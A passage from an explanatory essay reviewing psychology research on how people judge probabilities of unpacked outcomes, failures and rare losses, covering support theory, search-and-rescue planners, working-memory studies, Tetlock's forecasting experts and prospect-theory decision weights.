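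Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky developed the theory further in 1997. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes two of their results. When the alternative was accidental death, people gave a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide". They also gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to a trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Mentioning a hung jury may have corrected the estimate, because people may not have thought of that outcome. It is less clear what people learned from the longer description of homicide, since every killer is either an acquaintance or a stranger, though the wording may have reminded them of crimes of passion. Support theory predicts both increases, but not which one makes the estimate more accurate.

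### Examples that lower the estimate

Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted this kind of rise in three tests and found it in only two. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that unpacking a category into specific causes can even lower an estimate. In earlier work, students had given a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause".

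The 2001 experiment had 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One story described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets rather than loved all pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions have the same correct answer.

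Across the stories, the average estimate for the plain question was 56.2 out of 100. Adding a typical example to the question, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference (57.3). Adding an unlikely one, such as horses, lowered the average to 44.6, a drop that support theory rules out. Two more groups memorised a list of words that included the example and then answered the plain question. Their averages were about 55, whichever example they had seen. So having an unlikely example in mind did not lower the estimate unless the example was part of the question.

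Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people judge a general category by its typical members. Naming an unlikely member forces them to include it, and they may average the support for the members when they should add it. A list of failures that opens with far-fetched ones might therefore make failure seem less likely. The researchers think people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah, and add when they think about frequencies. If so, engineers who count failures should be less prone to the drop. But the result for natural deaths fits this suggestion poorly, because causes of death are as easy to count as homicides.

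### A search that stops early

*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) presents a model that can produce both the rise and the drop. In the model, a person samples explanations one at a time. At each step, the person compares the current explanation with a new one, which is usually similar. If the new one is more probable, the person moves to it. If it is, say, a quarter as probable, the person moves to it with probability 1/4 and otherwise keeps the current one. The judged probability of a category is the share of steps spent on explanations in that category.

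In their main example, a patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue, and the question is whether a gastrointestinal disease is the cause. If the question names food poisoning and stomach flu, the walk starts at explanations that fit the symptoms well. The thinker finds few better ones and tends to stay with them, so the estimate is higher than for the plain question, which names no examples. If the question names gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which are less likely here, many alternatives look better, so the thinker soon moves on, often to respiratory diseases, and the estimate is lower than for the plain question.

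Both effects shrink as the walk gets longer, because the starting point matters less. With enough steps, the thinker reaches the correct probability however the question is worded. In experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues produced both the rise and the drop with the same kind of task by changing which examples they named. The results only partly supported their predictions about time pressure and mental load. They also cite earlier experiments in which subadditivity decreased when people had more time to answer.

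The thinker in this model always compares two explanations correctly, and the model gives bad outcomes no extra decision weight. All the error comes from which possibilities the thinker visits, so the estimate depends on the breadth of the search. A longer search should raise the total if the thinker started from unlikely failures and lower it if the thinker started from likely ones.

Who compiles the list may also matter. Dasgupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judged a set of explanations less probable when they had thought of it themselves than when someone else had supplied it. In the model, this happens because people who come up with explanations also consider many alternatives. The students in the car experiment did not write their own lists, so their answers may overstate how much a list raises the estimates of the person who wrote it.

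### Where the hunter might be

Search-and-rescue planners learn to divide a search area into segments, give each a probability of containing the missing person, and reserve some probability for a catch-all called the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. They often seem to reserve too little. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the woods* that searches most often take too long because the person had left the area and the planners were slow to extend it.

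Hill gave 32 men, all experienced planners, a fictional case in which a deer hunter had gone missing in the woods in Nova Scotia. Streams and lakes surrounded most of the 29-square-kilometre search area, which left only a few ways out. Sixteen of the planners first put the probability that the hunter had left the area at 0.19 on average. They then considered five possible exits one at a time, and their probabilities for these added up to 0.72. When Hill asked again for the overall probability that the hunter had left, their average was 0.22.

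The other 16 judged five segments inside the area. Their probabilities for the segments added up to 1.07, which is impossible for places that don't overlap. Their overall estimate that the hunter was inside rose only from about 0.81 to 0.85. In all, 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts probabilities that added up to more than their first estimate of the whole. More experienced planners were no less prone to this. They also seemed more likely to raise their overall estimate after going through the parts, but that difference could have been due to chance.

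Considering the exits separately gave probabilities with a very large sum but barely changed the planners' overall estimate. An analyst who adds up the table would report a 0.72 probability that the hunter is outside the search area, while one who reads the same table and gives an overall judgement would report 0.22. The choice would affect the search. Suppose a search of the whole area has a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and it finds nothing. By Bayes's rule, the probability that he is outside rises to 0.90 for a planner who started at 0.72, and to 0.48 for one who started at 0.22.

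Some of the gap may come from how planners read the questions. A planner who took each one to mean "if he left, did he leave this way?" would give answers that add up to about 1. The sums varied enormously between planners, as we would expect if only some read the questions this way.

The hunter was fictional, so nobody can say which figure was closer to the truth. Hill considers having planners think about how the person might have left the area before they assign probabilities inside it, but worries that they might then abandon the area too soon. As a compromise, he suggests that half the planners list reasons why the person might have left while the other half work through the segments. Something like this makes sense under support theory, because listing the possibilities on both sides can keep a longer list on one side from determining the estimate.

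### Telling a correction from an inflated total

Adding up the parts is the easier check. Hill cites a study in which physicians judged the possible outcomes for a patient with heart disease, and their probabilities added up to 164% on average. If no two outcomes can happen together, a sum above 100% proves there is an error without anyone checking patient records, but it doesn't show where the error is. The planners whose estimate went from 0.19 to 0.72 may have overestimated the chance of each exit, underestimated the chance that the hunter had left at all, or both.

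Search-planning software can scale the parts down until they add up properly, but Hill points out that this can't repair an overall estimate that unpacking has already raised. Checking that "fail" and "not fail" add up to 1 is even less useful. Tversky and Koehler found that people's answers to two-way questions generally add up to 1, even though the wording can raise one answer and lower the other.

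A better test is to merge two entries on the list or split one, without adding any new causes. If the total changes, the wording has changed it. It also helps to ask how many plants out of 1,000 will fail, rather than the probability that one will. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies, though the question about the car already asked for frequencies and people still overlooked the missing causes.

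Estimates can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. Slovic and colleagues compared people's estimates of deaths from various causes with American health statistics. Participants' estimates for heart disease, cancer and stroke added up to about 76,000 deaths a year, which fit within their estimate of about 89,000 for all diseases, but the true total for all diseases was about 1.7 million.

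We can tell whether a new total is better than the old one only by comparing them with a record of what happened. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers at the time did not usually calculate a failure probability for new dams. An engineer whose list of causes adds up to 1 in 30,000 has probably left something out, while a total of 1 in 30 is justified only if there is reason to think that this dam is unusually dangerous.

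Checking estimates of rarer failures takes a long record. In 100 runs, agent A, with its short list, would expect two failures, while agent B, with its longer one, would expect between three and four, and chance could easily hide that difference. A thousand runs would usually be enough to show which agent's estimate was closer.

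## People who think of more possibilities

The students and mechanics in the car experiment worked from a list someone else had written. People also differ in how many possibilities they think of on their own, and psychologists' studies of how this affects probability estimates seem to conflict. In laboratory studies, people who could keep more alternatives in mind gave each one a lower probability. But when Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts' forecasts, had experts imagine more ways events might unfold, they raised their probability estimates.

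### What Bob will have for breakfast

The laboratory studies deal with *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while working on something else. Dougherty and Hunter (2003) found in *Probability judgment and subadditivity* that people with more working memory were less subadditive, meaning that their probabilities for separate possibilities exceeded the proper total by less. This held even after the researchers allowed for differences in short-term memory, the simpler ability to retain something briefly. People were more subadditive when they had to answer quickly.

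Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) used a similar task in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*. In their first experiment, 167 people imagined waiting tables at a diner where four regular customers each had a separate menu. Bob, for instance, always came for breakfast and ordered one of eight items. Over 50 days, participants saw him order the two most popular items 10 times each and the two least popular 3 times each. They then judged how likely he was to order each item, one at a time. The correct answers range from 6% to 20% and add up to 100%, because Bob always orders exactly one item.

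On average, participants' answers for the eight items added up to more than 260%. A little of the excess came from the answer keys, which only allowed multiples of 10%, and the rest came from the participants. Someone who knew every frequency and chose the nearest key each time would have reached 120%.

To measure working memory, the researchers had people read out an equation such as (4 × 3) − 3 = 9, say whether it was right, and then read out a word to remember. After two to six of these, participants had to recall the words in order. Those who recalled more words tended to give lower probabilities, but the correlations were weak, between −0.19 and −0.28, so working memory accounted for less than a tenth of the differences between people.

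### Why each share gets smaller

The explanation starts from support theory, in which people judge how likely a possibility is by comparing the evidence for it with the evidence for its alternatives. If they don't think of some alternatives, the possibility seems more likely than it is. For example, someone who wonders whether Bob will order pancakes, and can think only of waffles as an alternative, will overestimate the chance that he will.

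The table shows this calculation for Bob's menu, on the assumptions that an item's support equals the number of times Bob ordered it and that the most popular alternatives come to mind first. Sprenger and colleagues found that people did tend to recall the popular items first.

| Alternatives in mind | Estimate for a top item (correct: 20%) | Estimate for a bottom item (correct: 6%) | Total for all eight items |
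|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 292% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% | 188% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% | 125% |
| 7 | 20% | 6% | 100% |

On these assumptions, the totals in the experiment are about what we would expect if people compared each item with one or two others. The order of the items is the same in every row, which also fits the data. People with more working memory had lower totals but were no better at telling which items Bob ordered more often.

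Forgetting alternatives inflates the total more when all the possibilities are fairly weak. Another experiment by Sprenger and colleagues used menus on which one item had 15 orders, two others had 10 and 7, and the remaining five had one each. With two alternatives in mind, the same calculation gives a total of 119%, because two alternatives cover most of what Bob might order. For a flatter menu with orders of 10, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, it gives 190%. Dougherty and Hunter also found that people were more subadditive when all the plausible alternatives were weak. This matters for risk analysis because many systems have a long list of minor faults and no leading one.

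### Distracting people

A correlation with working memory could have another cause. People who score well on memory tests also tend to do well on tests of intelligence and mathematics, and may just know that probabilities should add up to 100%. Sprenger and colleagues therefore tried to change how many alternatives the same person could consider.

In the diner experiment with 167 people, participants had to remember between one and eight letters while they made each judgement. Their average total rose from 262% with one letter to 272% with eight. In another experiment, 73 students pressed keys in response to musical tones while they judged the items. When the tones came in a predictable order the total was 177%, and when the order was random it was 192%. (These totals leave out the two least popular items, so the correct figure was 88%.)

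The researchers argue that if the people with lower totals simply knew more mathematics, distraction would not have changed the answers. This argument is not conclusive, because applying a rule about totals takes attention, just as remembering waffles does. But with totals this high, it seems unlikely that many people were keeping count.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither of these two experiments counted the alternatives people considered. The one that had people remember letters came closest. After each judgement, participants filled in the missing letters of menu words, which should be easier for words already in mind. They completed about as many words when remembering eight letters as when remembering one, and those who completed more words from the right menu did not give lower probabilities. So distraction raised the estimates, but there was no direct sign that it made people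 consider fewer alternatives.

A third experiment, with 101 students, provides better evidence. This time the tones distracted people while they learned what the customers ordered, but not while they made their judgements later. Before judging, they recalled as many items as they could from two of the four menus. Those who had learned under heavier distraction recalled fewer items and gave higher totals. People who recalled more items gave lower totals, with correlations of −0.47 for the flat menus and −0.33 for the uneven ones. Once the researchers allowed for the number of items recalled, the distraction made no further difference to the totals.

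That is what we would expect if distraction raises estimates by shortening the list. It isn't proof, because someone who learned a menu badly will recall fewer items and may also make worse judgements for other reasons, such as random errors in memory. Suppose someone misremembers one day in ten, so that they remember a day when Bob had something else as a pancake day, or the reverse. An item he orders 6% of the time will then seem to come up on 14.8% of days (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 94%), and the estimates for all eight items will add up to 160%. Errors push up small probabilities because there are many more days when the item could be wrongly remembered than wrongly forgotten. But more errors should also have made people worse at ranking the items, and remembering extra letters had no detectable effect on that.

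The third experiment also contradicted one prediction of the researchers' own computer model, HyGene, which retrieves possibilities from a simulated memory and compares as many as it can hold at once. The model correctly predicted that a larger capacity would lower the total. But it also predicted that better learning would raise the total, because better learning makes the model retrieve more alternatives but strengthens the item being judged even more. In the experiment, students who had learned the menus better gave lower totals.

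### From menus to failures

These experiments measured only beliefs. Participants received a flat fee or course credit and did not bet on their answers, so the results can't show whether people with more working memory give rare outcomes less decision weight. The results also don't show that such people invent more possibilities, because everyone saw all eight items during the learning phase and participants differed in how many they could remember and compare.

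The menu also differs from a list of failures. The probabilities of Bob's possible breakfasts must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. A plant will most likely run normally, so the probabilities of its failures don't have to add up to 100%.

The engineer's support was 49 for a normal year, 0.8 for a burst pipe, 0.7 for a seized pump and 0.5 for any other failure. If she compares the burst pipe only with a normal year, she gives it a probability of 0.8/49.8, or 0.0161. If she also considers the other failures, she gives it 0.8/51, or 0.0157. Thinking of more failures hardly lowers her estimate, because a normal year already made up nearly all of the total support.

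The effect on the total is much larger. If she thinks only of the burst pipe when judging how likely a normal year is, her estimate is 49/49.8, which leaves a 0.016 risk of failure. If she thinks of every failure, her estimate is 49/51, which leaves a risk of 0.039. So the mechanism that lowers each estimate on a menu could slightly lower the estimate for each failure at a plant while more than doubling the estimated total risk. The diner experiments do not test this, because no item on Bob's menu corresponds to a normal year.

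They apply more directly once something has gone wrong. If the plant has stopped and the engineer can only think of the pipe and the pump, she gives the pipe a 53% chance (0.8/1.5) of being the cause. If she remembers that there are other causes, the figure drops to 40%. *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* lists medicine and fault detection in nuclear power plants among the professions that depend on thinking up explanations. An operator who can keep more causes in mind should be less likely to settle too early on the wrong one, but diagnosing a failure is a different skill from predicting whether the plant will fail.

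### Experts who imagine other outcomes

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways history could have gone differently. A covering law is a general rule that explains why an event turned out as it did. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons make great powers cautious can use this rule to explain why the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a war, and so has a reason to reject the idea that war was narrowly avoided. Experts strongly committed to such a theory, and those who liked to have questions settled, were more likely to reject claims that history nearly took another course.

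Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments in which they encouraged experts to think through specific what-if scenarios. Many experts surprised themselves, so their theories had not fixed their answers in advance. But the more effort they put into exploring alternative histories, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them. Although nobody can rerun a crisis to see how often it ends in war, probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 100% would reveal the error.

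Tetlock tried something similar with the future, in exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He borrowed the method from scenario consultants, who try to make businesses less overconfident by having them write detailed stories about different futures. His experts imagined various ways that Canada might break up and various paths for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan reports on Econlib that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities on the Canadian question added up to 158% on average.

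Scaling the numbers back down to total 100% would not necessarily correct them, as Hill warned about search planners' estimates. Suppose an expert starts with 80% for Canada staying together and 20% for a break-up. After writing several stories about how the country might break up, she gives 85% to its staying together and a total of 73% to the different kinds of break-up. These add up to 158%. If we divide everything by 1.58, the break-up gets 46%, more than twice her original estimate. This would be an improvement only if her original 20% had been much too low.

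According to Caplan, the exercise made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The total of 158% is an error however events turned out, but the effect on accuracy depends heavily on which questions were asked. Imagining dramatic change will usually make forecasts worse when little changes. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. If a few more people had voted for sovereignty, imagining a break-up might have made the experts' forecasts more accurate. Two countries aren't enough to show that the method usually makes forecasts worse.

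### Open-minded specialists

Tetlock divided his experts into *hedgehogs*, who interpret events through one big theory, and *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. This is a difference in cognitive style, not intelligence, so a brilliant person can be a hedgehog. The diner experiments are closer to measuring ability, since working memory is correlated with intelligence, but they don't show how open-minded the participants were.

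Caplan reports that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to the error. The part about foxes is believable because Tetlock and Lebow found that the experts most attached to a theory were also the most likely to dismiss alternative histories. Someone who thinks a story is absurd will not raise its probability much, however many details it has. The part about specialists also makes sense, because an expert on Canada can work out what Alberta would do if Quebec left, and so make the story more convincing to herself than an outsider could. But this part of the claim rests on the same two exercises, so it is less secure than the general finding that foxes forecast better.

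*Expert Political judgment*, Jason Collins's notes on the book, reports that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs: they were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. One reason was that they updated more when events went against them. Foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% as much as Bayes's rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence should have moved a forecast from 70% down to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

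So open-mindedness helped when new evidence gave people a reason to change a forecast. In the scenario exercises, the experts came up with the reasons themselves, and a vivid story could change their forecasts without any new evidence about Canada. The same willingness to take an unfamiliar idea seriously could explain why foxes did better on ordinary questions, where their totals started at about 100%, and worse after an exercise that had them dwell on one possibility after another.

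### One at a time, or all together

The diner experiments and the scenario exercises seem less contradictory when we consider how people used the extra possibilities. A student who remembers waffles while judging pancakes treats waffles as a competing possibility, which lowers the estimate for pancakes. An expert who writes a story about Quebec leaving Canada is adding detail to the outcome she will then judge, which may make it seem more likely to her.

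Writing a story about one outcome may also push the alternatives out of the expert's mind. Tetlock wrote, in a passage that Caplan quotes, that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The diner experiments were designed to study this same memory limit. Suppose an outcome starts with 2 units of support against 8 for everything else, so the expert gives it 20%. If writing the story doubles its support to 4, and she overlooks half the support for the alternatives, her estimate rises to 4/8, or 50%. If she does this for each outcome in turn, all her estimates can rise. HyGene similarly predicted that, with well-learned menus, a stronger case for the item being judged would outweigh the extra alternatives. The diner results contradicted that prediction, but it fits the scenario exercises rather well.

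On this account, how many possibilities someone thinks of matters less than whether they still have all of them in mind when they settle on a number. That is difficult when people judge items one at a time, and in the diner people who did so ended up with totals far above 100%, even without any storytelling. An obvious remedy is to list every outcome on one page and require the probabilities to add up to 100%.

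Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting project. According to Jason Collins's *Better forecasting*, some of its forecasters were trained to develop scenarios, including best and worst cases, and taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's best forecasters thought more open-mindedly and spent longer deliberating and updating their forecasts. Open-minded people can therefore forecast very well when they practise and get feedback, but this doesn't show how much the rule about totals contributed.

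Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, note that forecasters whose probabilities are consistent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, tend to be more accurate. They have developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand and apply those rules. Robert Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite earlier research in which giving more weight to the more consistent people in a group made the group's estimates more accurate. This is useful because an organisation can check whether someone's probabilities are consistent without waiting years to see whether the forecasts come true. But consistent estimates can still be badly wrong, like those people gave for deaths from disease.

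Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% also doesn't settle how the estimated risk should change when a list gets longer. An engineer who adds a failure to her list can lower either her older estimates or the probability of a normal year, and only the second raises her total risk. If she had been counting some cases of the new failure under the old ones, as people did with ambiguous causes in the car experiment, she should lower the old estimates. If she had assumed those cases would never happen, she should lower the probability of a normal year.

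## Lotteries: how much weight people give to rare outcomes

The search planners, the diner's waiters and the political experts all had to judge how likely something was. In a laboratory lottery, the experimenter lists the possible outcomes and states their probabilities. If people still pay more than 10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the reason must be the decision weight they give the loss or how they value the money.

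### How 1% comes to count as 4%

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated decision weights from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, and the student chose between it and each of a series of sure losses. A second, more finely spaced series narrowed down the sure loss the student found as bad as the gamble. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the median sure loss was $14, compared with an expected loss of $4. For a 1% chance of losing $200, it was $3, compared with an expected loss of $2.

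These prices also reflect how people value money. In prospect theory, losing $400 feels a little less than twice as bad as losing $200, and the researchers represented this by raising each amount to a power, with a median of 0.88. After this adjustment, the 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.052 in the first gamble and 0.025 in the second. Tversky and Kahneman summarised the answers with a curve:

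w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and smaller values of δ bend the curve more. The median δ for losses was 0.69. For a 1% loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. They add up to 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. The weight is therefore 0.0417/1.0508, or about 0.040, four times the probability.

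| Probability of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.775 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.945 | 1.0 |

The curve is steeper at both ends than in the middle. Raising the probability of a loss from 0 to 10% adds 0.170 to its weight, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.064. Tversky and Kahneman think people use impossibility and certainty as reference points, and notice a change in probability less the further it is from either one.

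The figures for very rare losses are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman describe the curve as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They used no gamble with a probability below 1%, so the weight of 0.0084 is an extrapolation. They also warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The losses were imaginary, and each student got a flat $25. However, Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Colin Camerer in which people who played their gambles for real gave essentially the same answers.

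When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, most of the students usually preferred the sure loss, but three usually preferred the gamble. All of them read the odds on a screen, and people who instead learn the odds by watching outcomes can behave quite differently.

### Insensitivity and pessimism

Someone can overweight a 1% chance of a loss for two reasons. *Likelihood insensitivity* means responding too little to differences between middling probabilities and too much when an outcome goes from impossible to possible, or from certain to uncertain. *Pessimism* means giving bad outcomes extra weight whatever their probability. Someone with likelihood insensitivity also overweights a small chance of winning, so they may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, while a pessimist buys only insurance.

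A formula based on the odds of an event, p/(1 − p), keeps these apart. It slightly generalises one by Zhang and Maloney that appears in a master's thesis, Prakash (2022), *Sampling-based probability construction explains individual differences in risk preference*:

w/(1 − w) = k × [p/(1 − p)]^γ

The exponent γ measures sensitivity, and a value below 1 flattens the curve. For losses, a multiplier k above 1 represents pessimism. An insensitive person with γ = 0.7 and k = 1 and a pessimist with γ = 1 and k = 2 give almost the same weight to a 10% chance of loss, 0.177 and 0.182. At a 90% chance, the insensitive person underweights the loss at 0.823 and the pessimist overweights it at 0.947. An experimenter who used only 10% losses couldn't tell these two people apart.

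The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study seem more insensitive to probability than pessimistic. They considered a 90% chance of losing $200 only as bad as a sure loss of $155, although the expected loss is $180. Students who put a higher price on small chances of winning also tended to pay more to avoid small chances of losing, as insensitivity predicts. This correlation was weak (0.23 in absolute value), but the answers were noisy. Even when students priced the same gamble in two different sessions, the correlation averaged only 0.55.

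### Do smarter people give rare losses more weight?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments on this question in *Probability Weighting and Cognitive Ability*. For one, they recruited people who differed widely in cognitive ability, described in an earlier version with the same title (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2018) as native-born South Koreans and North Korean refugees. In the other, each participant made lottery choices and took cognitive tests under different time limits, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across time limits.

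Lower scores and greater time pressure were both associated with more likelihood insensitivity. Low scorers distinguished less between middling probabilities and overreacted to extreme ones. Higher scorers' weights followed the stated probabilities more closely, which on the usual curve means they gave rare outcomes less extra weight. The 2018 version reports that the link between scores and insensitivity was stronger among people with lower scores, which suggests that extra ability matters less once someone can handle the numbers.

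The earlier version also links cognitive ability to optimism. This complicates the result for rare events, because a change in optimism can raise or lower the whole curve and partly offset a change in its slope. *Why North Korean Refugees are Reluctant to Compete* (Choi, 2021), a related study by some of the same researchers, suggests that people with lower ability may also be more pessimistic about competitions. Such beliefs could make someone cautious even if their decision weights were ordinary. The lotteries state the odds, which largely removes that source of caution, so their results are more useful here.

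Prakash predicted the opposite, that people with more working memory would overweight small probabilities more. In the thesis's model, people imagine playing a lottery several times and keep the results in working memory. They stop when they have seen both outcomes or when their memory is full, then estimate the rare outcome's probability as its share of the imagined plays. If the rare outcome never appears, the model sets its probability at 1%.

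Suppose an outcome has a 20% chance. A person whose memory has room for four imagined plays will miss it 41% of the time, and one with room for eight will miss it 17% of the time. Under these rules, the first person's estimate averages about 26% and the second's about 30%. Both are too high because of the stopping rule. Someone who stops as soon as the rare outcome appears may have imagined only two or three plays, so that outcome makes up a half or a third of them. If people always filled their memory before judging, their estimates would be about right on average.

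Prakash tested the prediction on 118 people, using a visual reasoning test as a stand-in for working memory. Each person faced one of four kinds of lottery: likely gains, unlikely gains, likely losses or unlikely losses. The 35 people who faced unlikely losses decided whether to buy insurance at various prices. The model predicted that higher scorers would be more cautious, but they were slightly less cautious, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

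The results for the other three kinds of lottery went in the predicted direction. But when Prakash reanalysed them with a method that allowed for differences between the price lists, only the result for likely losses was clearly different from zero. So the model has little support where it matters most for this question. It also makes beliefs hard to separate from weights, because people in the model know the stated probability but act on a different one they have imagined.

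There is far more evidence on risk aversion in general. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined the results of earlier studies. In 97 studies of gains, with about 90,700 participants, people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less risk averse. In 12 studies of losses, with about 4,500 participants, Lilleholt found no relationship.

Ability may still affect how people weigh losses. Most people overweight rare losses and underweight likely ones. If higher scorers are more sensitive to differences in probability, they will be less cautious than others about rare losses and more cautious about likely ones. A study that averages over both could find no difference in risk aversion even if the weights differ a great deal. But the result is evidence against any broad claim that smarter people avoid risky losses more.

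### Thinking about the same gamble in more ways

Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, found that higher scorers rarely multiplied each amount by its probability, which would be the obvious explanation if their weights are closer to the probabilities. In the study, 80 students at Florida State University made 40 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, using imaginary money. After each choice, they reported what they had been thinking.

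People with more working memory chose the option with the better expected value more often. The quarter with the highest working memory scores chose it 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the lowest quarter. Only three students reported calculating or estimating expected values on nearly every choice, and people with higher ability did not mention such calculations more often than others.

Students who more often chose the option with the better expected value also mentioned a larger number of simple considerations, such as restating a 30% chance of winning as a 70% chance of winning nothing, or noting that one prize was much larger than the other. The quarter who chose that option most often mentioned about 1.8 considerations per choice, and the quarter who chose it least often mentioned about 0.9. The number of considerations accounted for roughly a third of the differences between students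 in how often they chose the better option.

The more able students considered each gamble in more ways, which resembles a wider search but adds no scenarios, since each gamble had the same two outcomes for everyone. The most common remark in the experiment was that a probability was low. One of the lower-scoring students, choosing between losing $50 for sure and taking a 5% chance of losing $4,000, said only that 5% wasn't very big. That is a reason to take the gamble, although its expected loss is $200. Considering the choice in another way, such as by comparing the size of the losses, might have made this student more cautious.

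So thinking harder can raise the weight of a rare loss that someone was about to dismiss, or lower the weight of one that scared them. Cokely and Kelley's study is correlational, and students who cared more about the task may have both talked more and chosen better. But it offers a plausible reason why people with more ability would weight outcomes closer to their probabilities, correcting both overweighting and underweighting.

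### Noise that looks like weight

Low scorers may also just make more random errors. Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested this in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*. A large sample of Danish adults chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each row of a list. The riskier lottery became more attractive further down the list, so a consistent person would switch to it at some point and stay with it.

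Suppose Ann and Beth have identical preferences, but Beth sometimes chooses at random. If Ann would choose the safer lottery in only the first two of ten rows, Beth can choose it by mistake in eight rows and the riskier one by mistake in only two, so she will look more risk averse than Ann. If Ann would switch to the riskier lottery near the bottom of the list, Beth's mistakes will make her look less risk averse.

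Andersson and colleagues built one list of each kind. Higher scorers looked slightly less risk averse on the first (a correlation of −0.073) and slightly more risk averse on the second (0.114). When they combined the lists and allowed for low scorers making more errors, they found no remaining link between ability and risk aversion. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016).

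All of their lotteries had even odds, so they can't show how people weigh rare losses, but the same argument applies to those losses. Suppose someone weights every loss by its probability and faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000. She is offered insurance at 20 prices, from 2 to 40 in steps of 2. She should accept the first five offers, up to a price of 10. If she answers half the offers at random, she will accept 7.5 on average, and an experimenter who counts them will infer that she would pay up to 15. Now raise the chance of loss to 90% and offer insurance at 20 prices from 50 to 1,000 in steps of 50. She should accept 18 offers, up to a price of 900, but if she again answers half at random, she will accept only 14 on average, and the experimenter will infer a price of 700.

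She seems to overweight the rare loss and underweight the likely one, which is the pattern of likelihood insensitivity. But if the first list had offered every whole-number price from 1 to 12, the same carelessness would have implied a price of about 8 for the rare loss, and she would have seemed to underweight it.

This is a serious challenge to any link between low ability and insensitivity. Choi and colleagues report that the link held up when they controlled for potential confounders, and their time-pressure experiment shows that differences in upbringing or education can't explain all of it. But time pressure should also make people more careless, so the experiment can't fully separate noise from weighting. Lilleholt's results count against the noise explanation, because the share of cautious answers that a task allowed had no consistent influence on the link between ability and risk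 aversion across gains, losses and mixed gambles.

The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the best evidence suggests that higher scorers' choices follow stated probabilities more closely. This may be because they weigh probabilities differently or because they make fewer mistakes. None of these studies gives good evidence that higher scorers put more weight on rare losses.

### When the extra weight may be rational

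A sufficiently capable agent should get rid of heavier weights if they are only mistakes, but Buchak's theory offers a reason why it might keep them. If her man with the start-up faced a 1% chance of losing 1,000, he would square the 99% chance of avoiding the loss. This gives the loss a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, so he would pay up to 19.9 to avoid the risk.

Under expected utility theory, a gamble's value is the average of its possible outcomes, but a person who takes the gamble once gets only one of them. Buchak argues that people can reasonably disagree about how much a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of doing badly.

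An important objection is that the amount this person will pay for insurance depends on whether he considers his risks separately or together. Suppose he owns 1,000 machines, each with an independent 1% chance of failing and costing him 1,000, for an expected loss of 10,000. Squaring probabilities amounts to judging a gamble by the worse of two independent runs. A single machine has a 0.0199 chance of failing at least once in two runs, so if he considers the machines one at a time, he will pay 19.9 to insure each, or 19,900 in all. If he considers them together, he will pay only about 11,800, because 1,000 machines average ten failures per run and about 11.8 in the worse of two runs.

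By deciding case by case, he makes a thousand purchases that he would reject as a single plan. An agent that uses probabilities as its weights pays 10,000 whether it decides case by case or all at once. Buchak's agent could avoid the problem by committing to one policy for all the machines, but then it has to decide which risks belong together, and it may be tempted to drop the policy when it looks at a single machine.

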